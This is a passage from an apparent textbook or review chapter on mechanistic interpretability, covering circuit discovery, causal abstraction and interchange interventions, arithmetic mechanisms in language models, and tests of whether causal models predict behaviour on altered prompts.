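Exact patching is slow because every edge needs its own run. Attribution patching instead uses gradients to estimate all the effects at once. If an activation has the clean value $a$ and the corrupted value $a'$, and $m$ measures the output, the estimated effect of the patch is

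$$(a' - a)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}.$$

This estimate would be exact if the network were linear, but it can be badly wrong otherwise. Suppose $m = \mathrm{ReLU}(a)$, with $a = -1$ and $a' = 3$. The true effect is 3, but the slope at −1 is zero, so the estimate is zero. A refinement called EAP-IG averages the slope over several points between the two prompts. With five equal steps from −1 to 3, the slopes are 0, 1, 1, 1 and 1, which gives an estimate of 0.8 × 4 = 3.2.

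All these methods produce a list of important edges, but the list doesn't show which variables the parts compute. The hand-built equality network has 24 connections with nonzero weights. If we reverse the signs of the weights that leave $h_2$ and $h_4$, the same 24 connections remain, but the network now compares signed differences. On the input (1, 0, 0, 1), where neither pair matches, it outputs 1.01 instead of the correct 0. The weights contain the information about what the parts compute, but someone still has to interpret them. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) notes that researchers have increasingly automated the search for circuits, but explaining the parts still largely takes human analysis. The paper proposes the first benchmark for AI agents that try to explain them.

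### The circuit for indirect object identification

The sentence about Mary and John comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), the best-known circuit study. Its task, indirect object identification, is the one used in the tests on untrained Pythia models described earlier. GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads, prefers the right name in 99.3% of such sentences. The researchers measured this preference by the logit difference, the gap between the two names' scores before the model turns scores into probabilities. The average was 3.56.

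They worked backwards from the output. Path patching, a version of activation patching that changes a head's effect only along chosen paths, let them separate its direct effect on the output from its effect through other heads. They ended up with 26 heads in seven classes:

| Heads | What they do in this sentence |
|---|---|
| Previous token | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
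| Duplicate token | At the second "John", find the first one and record its position |
| Induction | Do the same job by way of the token after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition (S for subject) | At the end, read from the second "John" and steer the name movers away from the first |
| Name mover | At the end, attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
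| Backup name mover | Copy the name if the regular name movers stop working |

Several experiments support these descriptions. For example, Wang and colleagues calculated what the name movers would output if they attended entirely to a given name. That name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

Another experiment comes close to identifying a variable by testing whether the duplicate token and induction heads pass on the repeated name itself or only the position where it first appeared. The researchers replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from sentences in which the first "John" was in the other position. The logit difference fell by at least 88% of the amount it fell when they replaced the S-inhibition heads' outputs. When they changed the name but kept its position, the fall was less than 8% as large. So these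 heads mainly pass on a position, which can't be inferred from the edges alone.

On its own, the circuit achieved 87% of the full model's logit difference. But when the researchers disabled all the name movers in the full model, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because the backup heads took over. They therefore added a test of completeness, in which they removed the same heads from both the circuit and the full model and compared the results. The results were similar for most sets of heads, but for the worst sets that a search could find, they differed by as much as 87% of the original logit difference. The circuit can do most of the task, but it leaves out other parts that GPT-2 can use.

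### From heads to variables

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, define an interpretation as a causal model that abstracts a circuit and whose outputs match the circuit's to within a stated error. This puts the circuit between the network and the high-level model, and suggests a procedure:

1. Find a circuit and check that it recovers the behaviour.
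2. Treat the circuit as the low-level model, with its components' activations as variables.
3. Propose high-level variables and assign a group of components to each.
4. Swap each group's activations between inputs and compare the output with the causal model's prediction.
5. Repeat the swaps on other kinds of input without changing the groups.

Mueller and colleagues tested a causal model of indirect object identification using the circuit that Wang and colleagues had identified. The model has one variable for the position of the repeated name and another for the name itself. Wang and colleagues had found that the four S-inhibition heads carry both signals. Both signals steer the name movers away from "John", but position has the larger effect.

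Suppose the base is the usual sentence and the source is "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". The source has a different repeated name, in a different position. The causal model predicts the logit difference in favour of "Mary" from whether each signal still fits the base sentence:

| Copied from the source | Position to avoid | Name to avoid | Predicted logit difference |
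|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Second | John | $c + \alpha + \beta$ |
| Position | First | John | $c - \alpha + \beta$ |
| Name | Second | Mary | $c + \alpha - \beta$ |
| Both | First | Mary | $c - \alpha - \beta$ |

The constants $\alpha$ (for position) and $\beta$ (for the name) come from fitting a linear model to measured logit differences. Copying everything from all four heads would test only the last row, so to test the middle rows, the researchers had to find where each signal is stored.

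The best division of whole heads assigned three of the four to position and the other to the name. DAS, which could pick out directions within the heads, reduced the mean squared error from 2.45 to 2.20 for position and from 2.82 to 2.08 for the name. So the two variables are at least partly separable. But a mean squared error of 2.08 means the prediction is typically off by about 1.4, which is large compared with the average logit difference of 3.56 in Wang and colleagues' sentences. Some of this error probably reflects differences between sentences that a model with only two yes-or-no signals can't capture.

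The fifth step is the least developed. The new names in the benchmark's private test set are a start, but changes to the sentence structure would be a harder test. For example, GPT-2 small picks the wrong name 23% of the time if an extra sentence repeats "Mary".

Testing a causal model on the circuit alone can also be misleading. Wang and colleagues imagine a model with two identical circuits, either of which can produce the answer on its own. In the simplest case, units $u$ and $w$ both copy an input $x$, which is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. A pruned circuit might keep $u$ and hold $w$ at 0. The causal model $x \to V \to y$, with $V$ matched to $u$, then correctly predicts the result of every swap. But in the full network, if the base has $x = 1$ and the source has $x = 0$, swapping $u$ leaves the output at 1, because $w$ is still 1. The causal model predicts 0, which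 we get only if we swap both units. Even if a causal model passes on the circuit, we need to repeat the swaps in the full network and look for duplicates that the pruning removed.

### A benchmark with two tracks

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark has separate tracks for circuits and causal variables. For a circuit $C$ of the full network $N$, the first track measures faithfulness as

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)},$$

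where $m$ is the logit difference and $\varnothing$ is the network with every component patched. A circuit that prefers the right answer as strongly as the full network scores 1. Mueller and colleagues calculate $f$ at many circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges upwards, so that no method benefits from a convenient choice of size.

They then summarise the resulting curve in two ways. The area under it is larger when small circuits do the task well. The area between the curve and 1 is smaller when circuits behave like the full network. The two measures can rank circuits differently. For example, a circuit without the negative name movers might favour the right name more strongly than GPT-2 does, which would improve the first score and worsen the second. The second measure is more useful for predicting the network's mistakes.

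EAP-IG did best on average. On indirect object identification in GPT-2, its distance from the full network's behaviour was 0.03, compared with 0.75 for random circuits. Exact patching did about as well there, at 0.02, but in the language model Qwen-2.5 its distance was 0.49, compared with 0.02 for EAP-IG. Mueller and colleagues suggest that exact patching did worse because it is slow, so they had to use fewer examples. It also measures edges one at a time, which may not predict the effect of removing many together.

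The benchmark also includes a network that its creators trained to contain a known circuit, which let them check how well each method ranked the true edges above the others. A perfect ranking scores 1, and guessing scores about 0.5. EAP-IG scored 0.71 or 0.81, depending on the version, and exact patching scored 0.28. The version that scored 0.71 did best on faithfulness overall, so the most faithful method isn't necessarily the best at finding the true edges.

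Results also depend on the task and on how researchers select edges. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared circuits of equal size on a copying task. In models with at least 160 million parameters, EAP-IG circuits recovered only 2–15% of the model's accuracy, while ACDC circuits recovered 79–99%. They attribute this gap to EAP-IG ranking edges separately, so the edges it selects may not connect. In the 2025 competition based on the benchmark, Arad and colleagues report improvements from averaging several methods and from discarding edges whose estimated effect changed sign between samples of the data.

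The second track measures how well methods find causal variables, and DAS generally did best. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than the ordinary dimensions of the activation vector, so features learned without a causal model may not correspond to the variables in one. Only the experiment on the S-inhibition heads combines the two tracks, because the other tests of variables search the residual stream without using a circuit.

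### Attribution graphs and supernodes

Anthropic's attribution graphs, introduced in 2025, use features rather than attention heads as nodes. The researchers replace a model's MLP blocks with an auxiliary network whose features are easier to interpret. For a single prompt, they then calculate how strongly each active feature affects later features and the output. Even after pruning, a graph can contain too many features to read, so they group features with related meanings and roles into "supernodes".

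One of their prompts asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A supernode of features related to Texas contributes to the answer "Austin". When the researchers replaced these features with features for California from another prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". In causal abstraction, the supernode is a proposed variable for the state, and the replacement is an interchange intervention on it.

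The grouping depends on human judgement, and a few successful replacements are much weaker evidence than a high IIA over many pairs of inputs. The original graphs also took the attention patterns as given, so they couldn't explain why a head attends to one word instead of another. This is central to indirect object identification, because the S-inhibition heads change what the name movers attend to. Anthropic researchers later extended the method to trace attention patterns back to features.

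### Many circuits for one mechanism

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether two circuits for the same task work differently when their edges differ. They used a copying task in which each prompt contains five words, a target word, ten unrelated words, and then the first five words again. The model should predict the target. In the corrupted prompt, random words replace the repeated five.

Four conditions each used prompts whose words all came from one frequency band, so they were about equally common in the model's training data. The bands were matched for word length, and a fifth condition mixed them as a control. The researchers ran ACDC three times for each condition in each of five Pythia models, with fresh prompts each time, which gave 75 circuits. The models had 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

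The models seemed to treat rare and common words differently, judging by the edges in their circuits. In every model, circuits from the same band shared slightly more edges than circuits from different bands. In the largest model, for example, the average overlap was 38.5% within bands and 36.6% between them. Circuits for rarer words were also larger in all but the smallest model. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands got 92.1% of answers right on the two more common bands, but circuits from the more common bands got only 71.7% right on the rarer ones.

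Other tests suggested that the computation was the same. The researchers sorted the edges by how many of the five conditions they appeared in:

- Edges that appeared in only one condition got no answers right on their own. When the researchers added them to the edges common to all conditions, they improved accuracy on other bands 81–97% as much as on their own band.
- Edges common to all five conditions recovered between 14% and 71% of the full circuit's accuracy, with the lowest share in the largest model.
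- Edges that appeared in at least three conditions made up at least 99% of the remaining shortfall in the models above 70 million parameters.

The larger circuits for rare words transferred better mainly because they contained most of the edges in the smaller ones. Three circuits from the same band also differed greatly from one another. In the largest model, only 21–27% of the edges appeared in all three, yet each circuit did about as well on the prompts used for another circuit as on its own. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that ACDC picks one of many workable subgraphs. The example with $u$ and $w$ shows how this can happen. ACDC can remove either unit but then has to keep the other, so a tiny difference in the data or the order of testing could decide which one it keeps.

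They also swapped activation vectors at the final word between prompts from different bands. IIA was at least 0.94 in the four larger models and almost the same within and between bands. However, the swaps worked best in late layers, such as layer 23 of 24 in Pythia-410M, where the vector may hold little except the answer. The heads involved provide better evidence about the intermediate steps. In a known copying mechanism, previous token heads mark what came before each word, and induction heads use these marks to find the word to copy. Between 85% and 100% of this mechanism was in the part common to all conditions.

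To check whether these tests can detect real differences between mechanisms, the researchers trained small transformers to copy an answer from the prompt after one cue and recall it from a memorised table after another. In six of these models, disabling groups of components confirmed that the two tasks used different components. In these models, the edges specific to one task gave no benefit on the other. A smaller study of subject-verb agreement again found different edges that transferred well between bands, although circuits for rarer words were not consistently larger.

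The way researchers test a circuit can hide all this. Suppose a head has 100 outgoing edges and a circuit contains one of them. Edge-level evaluation keeps only that edge, but source-level evaluation keeps all 100. For the edges common to all five conditions, source-level evaluation raised apparent accuracy by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and 85 in the largest. Most circuit studies keep whole components in this way. Wang and colleagues did too, so their 87% doesn't show that the particular edges between the heads are sufficient.

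The results don't rule out every difference between rare and common words. ACDC kept or removed each edge at all word positions together, so it would have missed a difference between bands that used the same edge at different positions. The models also settled on their prediction later for rare words, 78–90% of the way through the layers compared with 61–72% for common words.

### One network and many explanations

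Méloux and colleagues found even more alternatives in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Several algorithms can compute XOR. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another checks whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, and outputs 1 if either is true.

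The search found 85 subnetworks that got every answer right. The units of each subnetwork could be labelled as logic gates in about 536 ways on average, which makes 45,543 explanations in total. The researchers also tried to align two algorithms with the network directly, and found 159 alignments with perfect IIA, including some for each algorithm. When they increased the width of the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit explanations grew from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect alignments from 8 to 3,700.

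The larger counts come from a fairly weak test. A labelling passed if each unit's activations on ordinary runs were consistent with its gate, much like the local test from the last section. Swaps ruled out far more labellings, but still left 159 alignments. XOR also has only four possible inputs, ignoring the small amount of noise added in training, so there is little behaviour to tell explanations apart. When the researchers trained one network on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates. But they also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. Preferring the simplest explanation didn't narrow these down to one, because many were about equally simple.

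Sun and Toneva respond by comparing sets of circuits instead of single ones. They treat two interpretations as equivalent if the same circuits implement both. To test whether two networks share an interpretation, they make variants of each by altering components outside its circuit, which should leave the mechanism unchanged. They check whether variants of the same network have more similar activations than variants of different networks. The score is close to 0 if variants of the same network are always more similar, and close to 1 if neither kind of pair is consistently more similar.

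The method was tested on 600 transformers that used six known algorithms to check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the algorithms sorted the list and two counted its items. The sorting algorithms scored 0.43 on average when compared with one another, but only 0.01 when compared with the counting ones. On indirect object identification, average scores were 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family and 0.13 between the two. This fits earlier studies that found one circuit in GPT-2 models and another in Pythia models. But models in the same family have similar designs and training data, which could also make their activations alike. The method also doesn't identify which algorithm two networks share.

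### Does this favour the higher level?

The copying results seem to support higher-level explanation. ACDC produces a different list of edges every time it is run, while "find the earlier occurrence and copy the next word" stays true for every band. This rule would therefore be more useful than a list of edges for predicting how Pythia handles a fifth band.

Stability can't be the only criterion, because the least informative description is always the most stable. Even a bare rule such as "predict the target word" counts as a causal model, and Sun and Toneva point out that every circuit with the right outputs implements it. Judged by stability alone, that rule would beat any account of the mechanism. A high-level model's extra variables are justified only if the model correctly predicts the effects of interventions that the rule doesn't cover. For copying, one such variable would be the position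 of the earlier occurrence. Researchers could swap that position between prompts from different bands, in the layers before the network retrieves the answer. A successful swap of this kind would be better evidence of a shared mechanism than one that may only transfer the finished answer.

Moving to the higher level also doesn't make the explanation unique, since both XOR algorithms had perfect alignments. Méloux and colleagues consider the possibility that this doesn't matter, as long as an explanation lets us predict and control the network. That seems reasonable for the inputs and interventions on which the rival explanations agree. But, as with the duplicate units in the last section, we can't infer from their agreement on zeros and ones what the network will do with an input such as (1, 0.5). We can compute an output for that input using the circuit's actual weights, but it may differ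 from the full network's if the pruning removed a part that matters only for such inputs.

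## What if the network follows no single algorithm?

Each causal model so far describes one way of doing a task, and researchers test it on all inputs alike. But a network might use one method for some inputs and another for the rest, or combine many crude rules that are each unreliable alone. Addition is a good test case because researchers have described some of the same language models both as using many narrow rules and as following a single algorithm.

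### Many narrow heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four language models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They focused on Llama3-8B, which receives a number like 226 as a single token rather than as separate digits. Using activation patching, they found a circuit with an average faithfulness of 0.96 across the four basic operations. A few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, where the MLP blocks in the second half of the network produce the answer.

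Only about 200 neurons in each of those layers, or 1.5%, matter much. The researchers plotted each neuron's response to every pair of numbers, and most of the plots showed simple patterns. One neuron responded to subtractions with an answer between 150 and 180 and raised the scores of answers in that range. Others responded to a remainder, such as whether the first number was even, or to particular digits. The paper calls this a "bag of heuristics".

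Suppose that three neurons of these kinds respond to 27 + 64:

| Heuristic | Some of the answers it favours |
|---|---|
| The sum is between 90 and 100 | 90, 91, 92, 93 |
| The sum is odd | 81, 91, 93, 101 |
| The sum ends in 1 | 81, 91, 101 |

Only 91 gets support from all three. If the first neuron responds too weakly, 81 and 101 become almost as likely as 91, so the network may be wrong by exactly ten.

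An algorithm matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one type of heuristic. This figure doesn't measure how much of the model's behaviour the heuristics explain, and the matching was sometimes lenient. A neuron matched if a heuristic covered at least 60% of the prompts that activated the neuron most. A heuristic that covers half of all prompts, such as "the first number is even", would already cover 50% of those top prompts if the prompts were ranked at random.

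Switching neurons off gave better evidence. When the researchers disabled all the neurons for one heuristic, accuracy fell from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on the prompts it covered, and by less on other prompts. They also chose neurons to disable for each prompt, using only its numbers and the right answer. This lowered accuracy much more than disabling the same number of neurons for unrelated heuristics. So, unlike a bare rule, this list of rules predicts the effects of some interventions.

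The list was less useful for predicting mistakes. On average, more heuristic neurons matched the prompts that Llama got wrong than the ones it got right. But together, these neurons raised the score of the right answer slightly less on the prompts that Llama got wrong. We can't work out the size of this effect from the rules alone, because it depends on how active each neuron is on each prompt.

### Addition by rotation

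Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, described addition as a single algorithm. They studied sums of two numbers below 100 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, which got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of them right. They found that nine quantities describe much of how these models represent a number $a$:

$$a, \quad \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T}, \quad \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T} \qquad \text{for } T = 2, 5, 10 \text{ and } 100.$$

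The first quantity places the number on a line. Each cosine and sine pair places it on a circle, like a clock hand that goes round once every $T$ steps. When $T = 10$, for example, the hand's position gives the number's last digit. Kantamneni and Tegmark call the whole shape a generalised helix.

The models could then add two numbers by adding the angles of their hands. Here is 27 + 64 on each clock:

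| Steps on the clock | Angle for 27 | Angle for 64 | Angle for the sum | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 0° | 180° | The sum is odd |
| 5 | 144° | 288° | 72° | It is 1 more than a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 252° | 144° | 36° | It ends in 1 |
| 100 | 97.2° | 230.4° | 327.6° | Its last two digits are 91 |

The hundred-step clock would be enough if its angles were exact. But 91 and 92 are only 3.6 degrees apart on it, so a little noise could make them hard to tell apart. They are 36 degrees apart on the ten-step clock and on opposite sides of the two-step clock. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that the models use circles because of this protection against noise. When they tried to add numbers using only each number's position on the line in GPT-J, fewer than 20% of sums up to 100 were correct.

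To test the description, they gave GPT-J a sum with the wrong first number and replaced that number's activations with the nine-quantity approximation for the right one. At the best layer, this raised the right answer's score by 7.21, while using the real activations raised it by 8.34. An approximation fitted to 80% of the numbers also worked on the other 20%, but one fitted after shuffling the numbers had no such effect. MLP blocks 14 to 18 seem to build the helix for the sum, and blocks 19 to 27 turn it into an answer.

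Rotation requires the network to combine two angles. It could do this with the identity $\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$, but Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate this calculation. The helix described the sum less well in Llama than in the other two models, so Llama may use other methods as well.

The description helps to explain GPT-J's mistakes. When GPT-J answered with a wrong number, that number was ten too low in 45.7% of cases and ten too high in 27.9%. Numbers that differ by ten, such as 81, 91 and 101, have the same position on the clocks with 2, 5 and 10 steps, so only the 100-step clock and the line can separate them. A failure to carry could also produce answers that are ten too low, but the units digits were no more likely to add up to ten or more in those cases than in GPT-J's other mistakes. So errors of ten alone wouldn't show that Llama's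 carry variable, which may be spurious, is real.

### Months, weekdays and ordinary sums

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "What is six months after August?" Llama represents the months on a circle, so it could answer by rotating August halfway round. They found that Llama adds 6 + 8 to get 14 instead, then converts 14 into February. The corresponding causal model has an intermediate variable for the sum, and its output depends only on that sum and the kind of answer required.

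They used DAS to find where this happens. Just before the MLP block in layer 18, they could swap the starting month between prompts with an IIA of almost 100%. Just after the block, the IIA for the starting month was about 80 percentage points lower, and they could now swap the answer. The pattern was similar for weekdays, hours and ordinary sums.

The more convincing experiments moved the result from one task to another. Copying it from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months usually made Llama answer "February". Copying it in the other direction never made Llama answer with a month, and it produced the number the causal model predicts in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were 100 too high, such as 114 for 14. Llama also represented 3 and 15 differently at this point, although both become March.

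Researchers can use this causal model to locate a mistake. Llama gets many questions wrong when the count runs past December, such as "What month is twenty months after October?" When the researchers copied results from the month questions it had got wrong into ordinary sums, the correct total appeared 63% of the time. So Llama had often added correctly and then failed to turn a total like 30 into a month.

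In layer 18, 28 neurons, about 0.2% of that MLP block, do most of this addition. Disabling them reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while disabling all the other neurons in the block reduced it only to 86%. Each of the 28 responds at regular intervals as the sum increases. Two track whether the sum is odd or even, and without them Llama gives more probability to neighbouring answers of the wrong parity. The responses of others repeat each time the sum grows by 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. When the question concerns months, weekdays or hours, about 17 of the 28 multiply a signal about the starting point by a signal about the number of steps. The identity for adding angles needs products of this sort.

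These neurons are evidence that the "bag of heuristics" and the rotation account partly describe the same thing. Nikankin and colleagues would call a neuron that responds whenever the sum ends in 1 a heuristic, but it also corresponds to a position on the ten-step clock. The rotation account explains more about how the neurons fit together and describes each one with just a period and a starting position. It may not cover all of them, though. Kantamneni and Tegmark themselves note that the earlier study found patterns in Llama's neurons unlike those in GPT-J.

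### A sum outside the tests

The accounts lead to different expectations about a sum such as 427 + 364 = 791, which uses larger numbers than the main experiments in the three papers.

A list of heuristics for smaller sums is only a partial guide to larger ones. The rules about odd numbers and last digits should still apply, but we would have to check whether Llama has neurons for sums near 790. The rotation account predicts that the last two digits will usually be right and that wrong answers will often be off by a multiple of 10 or 100. This assumes that Llama uses the same clocks for three-digit numbers, which is uncertain because GPT-J represents numbers differently from 100 upwards.

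Feucht and colleagues' account also predicts the result of an intervention. If Llama forms the sum 791 in layer 18, copying it into a question about months should produce November, because 791 is 11 more than a multiple of 12. Llama already struggles to convert 30 to a month, so we should expect it to fail often with 791. It could fail even if it had added the numbers correctly, so copying 791 into another ordinary sum would be a better test of the addition.

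### Heuristics as variables

A causal model can also contain heuristics, such as the separate number and unit cues in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*. The language model Qwen3-4B made most of its mistakes on lengths that are close, such as 110 cm and 1.2 m, where the two cues tend to disagree. In these cases, which number is larger and which unit is larger were alone enough to explain 76% of the variation in Qwen3-4B's preference, while the true difference in length explained only 2%.

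In the DAS test, swapping the number difference and the unit difference worked better than swapping the two lengths on a common scale, so Qwen seems to keep numbers and units partly separate. But the causal model in this test added the exact differences, which always gives the right answer. So the experiment supports the two variables but doesn't test the crude way of combining them that best predicted Qwen's mistakes. To test that combination, the researchers could swap the cues in close cases and check whether Qwen makes the mistakes that the crude version predicts.

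### Different causal models for different inputs

If a network uses different methods for different inputs, researchers can let the causal model depend on the input. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* develops this idea using GPT-2 small, trained to add three numbers from 1 to 10. The researchers could swap each number separately in the first four layers, but only the total by layer 11. In between, a causal model that adds the first two numbers before the third fitted better than models that add them in other orders, but none fitted well. An IIA of 70% in these layers is hard to interpret because the causal model could be right for most inputs or misleading for all of them.

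A combined causal model divides the inputs into cases $\Delta_1, \ldots, \Delta_k$ and assigns a causal model to each. If $V$ is a variable of model $j$, its new function is

$$\mathcal{F}^*_V = \begin{cases} \mathcal{F}^{\,j}_V & \text{if the input is in } \Delta_j, \\ \varnothing & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The symbol $\varnothing$ means that the variable is inactive. For example, the combined model might add the first two numbers first when the opening number is at most 3, and the last two first when it is larger. One of the models is the trivial model, which computes the whole answer in one step. It has a perfect IIA but says nothing about intermediate steps. The paper measures the strength of a combined model by the share of inputs that don't need the trivial model:

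$$\text{strength} = 1 - \frac{\text{number of inputs assigned to the trivial model}}{\text{number of inputs}}.$$

To choose the cases, the researchers test every pair of inputs under each causal model and set a minimum IIA. A greedy algorithm then finds the largest group of inputs it can on which one model reaches that minimum, sets the group aside and repeats the search on the remaining inputs.

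The result is a trade-off between accuracy and coverage. With a minimum accuracy of 0.8, even single causal models covered all the inputs, so combining them gained nothing. With stricter minimums, combinations covered more inputs than single models did. In a second task, GPT-2 evaluated 64 short logical expressions. When the researchers required perfect accuracy, single causal models covered at most half of the expressions, while two of the combinations covered 75% and 88%.

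These figures don't show that the cases would help with new inputs. The algorithm chose each case using the results of the swaps, and the experiments used every possible input, so none were left for a separate test. The cases also didn't have to be ones that anyone could describe, so a case might be "sums with a small first number" or a list of sums with nothing in common.

### Finding where a causal model holds

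*Bucketing the Good Apples* adds a step that addresses this. The researchers look for a large group of inputs in which at least 98% of pairs give the predicted result for swaps in both directions. They then train a classifier to recognise new members of the group. The search for a set of sentences in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* was similar, but there a single failed swap kept two sentences out of the same set.

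In one experiment, GPT-2 learned to decide whether a statement of the form "(A and B) or C" is true, where A, B and C each compare two tokens. The researchers first used the final answer as their only variable. At one place in the network, DAS gave this variable an IIA of about 0.78. Their method then split the inputs into two groups with high IIA, according to whether "A and B" was true. When "A and B" is false, the answer depends only on C, so activations that hold C look as if they hold the answer. When "A and B" is true, the answer is always "true", so swaps within that group are unlikely to fail.

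The researchers therefore made "A and B" its own variable. Repeating the procedure separated A from B and recovered the full graph. It also distinguished "(A and B) or C" from "(A or C) and (B or C)", although the two formulas always give the same answer. Dividing the inputs was a temporary step here that led to a single causal model for all of them.

In an experiment on the language of cities, by contrast, an attempt to swap a city's language in Llama-3.1-8B without changing its other attributes had an IIA of only 14.3%. The method found two groups with an IIA of about 98%, but one consisted mainly of English-speaking cities and the other mainly of Spanish-speaking ones. Swapping the language between two English-speaking cities shouldn't change the answer, so a high IIA within such a group mostly shows that the swap doesn't disrupt the model's answers. The paper concludes that the activations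 separate a few large languages but don't represent language in general.

### Several mechanisms at once

A network might also use several mechanisms together on the same input. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, gave language models lists such as "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea", followed by a question about one of the people. In their example, the base asks what Tim loves. The source has the list "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, and Tim loves tea", and asks what Ann loves. They copied the activations at the last token from the source into the base, just before the model retrieves the answer. Three mechanisms then predict three different answers:

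- A positional mechanism looks in the second place in the list, because Ann came second in the source, and finds "jam".
- A lexical mechanism looks for Ann and finds "ale".
- A reflexive mechanism follows a pointer to the source's answer and finds "pie".

With 20 people in the list, the positional mechanism dominated near the ends. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of Gemma-2-2B's answers, and many of the other answers came from nearby places. The researchers therefore combined all three mechanisms in one causal model. If they point to places $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$, the score for the answer in place $i$ is

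$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}\big(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2\big) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_R\}.$$

The first term is a bell curve centred on the positional guess, and its width depends on the place in the list. The other two terms each raise the score of one answer.

This causal model's predictions averaged 0.95 on a scale where 1 means identical probabilities. The positional mechanism alone averaged 0.44, below the 0.5 for treating all places as equally likely. With 20 places, the combined model has 44 adjustable numbers and describes 8,000 combinations of $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$. But it was fitted to averages over 150 swaps for each combination, so it may be less accurate for a single prompt. The swaps copied the whole activation vector, so they don't show where each signal is stored.

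### When a causal model turns into a list

One objection is that we could make any causal model fit by adding cases. Whenever a swap fails, we could put the two inputs in different cases. With enough cases, the causal model would just list what the network does on each kind of input, as a rule-based account does.

The usual reply is that each case still makes claims about interventions. If a case says that GPT-2 adds the first two numbers first, we can swap their sum between any two inputs in that case and the prediction may fail. But the claims become fewer as the cases become smaller. A combined model makes no prediction when the base and the source belong to different cases, because the variable is inactive in one of them. If case $i$ contains a share $s_i$ of the inputs, leaving out those assigned to the trivial model, the share of swaps that the model covers is

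$$\sum_i s_i^2.$$

Two equal cases that together cover 88% of the inputs therefore cover only about 39% of the swaps. If every input has its own case, the only swaps left are between an input and itself, which never change anything, so the causal model just lists the answer for each input. The cities example shows that this can happen even with large cases, if the variable hardly varies within them.

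Length also matters, since it was one of the four criteria for a fair comparison. A list of the answers to all 64 logical expressions takes 64 bits, one per answer. If a combined model covers 48 of the expressions and the choice has no pattern, specifying which 48 takes about 49 bits. Specifying which of two causal models applies to each of the 48 could take up to 48 more. The combined model would then be longer than the list, even without counting the graphs. The ordinary rules of logic are much shorter than either and always give the right answer.

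However, neither the rules nor the list of answers predicts any swaps. The fairer comparison is with a list of swap results, which grows with the square of the number of inputs. For one variable and a case with $n$ inputs, it has about $n^2$ entries. If each entry is true or false and the alignment map takes $m$ bits to write down, the causal model is shorter only when $n^2$ is greater than $m$, or

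$$n > \sqrt{m}.$$

Describing the case and its graph raises the threshold further. In the logic task, the map picked out 256 dimensions from 11,520, which takes about 2.9 million numbers to specify. At 16 bits each, a case would need roughly 7,000 inputs before its causal model was shorter than the list, but the whole task has only 64 inputs. This estimate is crude, because a smaller map might work nearly as well. In the three-number task, 64 dimensions gave results similar to 256.

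The threshold applies to each case that needs its own map, so splitting a causal model into more cases soon becomes demanding. It is much less demanding if the cases share a map, or if we can turn the boundary between them into a variable, as with "A and B". The account of Llama's addition also has this advantage, because the same small group of neurons adds numbers for ordinary sums, months, weekdays and hours. A new task of this kind might need only a new conversion step.

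## Do causal models predict behaviour on unseen inputs?

Most of the experiments so far tested what happens when researchers change a network's activations, whereas users change the input. A causal model could correctly predict the effect of every activation swap on familiar prompts and still fail to predict the network's behaviour on a prompt in another language or format.

Researchers have tried two ways of using a network's internals to predict its behaviour on new inputs. One is to run the network on the new input and use its activations to judge whether its answer is right, so that users can be warned if it seems wrong. The other is to forecast the network's behaviour using only its activations on familiar inputs, which could let developers know what to expect before anyone sends the new input.

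### Checking Llama's answers

The most direct test of causal variables is in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. The paper took causal models from earlier studies and used DAS to find their variables in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on familiar prompts that Llama answered correctly. It then changed the prompts without changing the task.

| Task | Causal variable | Alterations |
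|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | Position of the right name | Chinese names; the sentence retold as a story with a question |
| Say whether a price lies between two others | Whether it is above the lower price, and whether it is below the upper one | Another currency symbol; typos |
| Name a city's country | The country | A prompt in Japanese; example cities that all come from one country |
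| Answer multiple-choice questions | Position of the answer | Options labelled "Alfa", "Bravo" and so on; an extra option claiming that A is correct |
| Pretend not to know Harry Potter | Whether to refuse | Longer passages; a reworded request |

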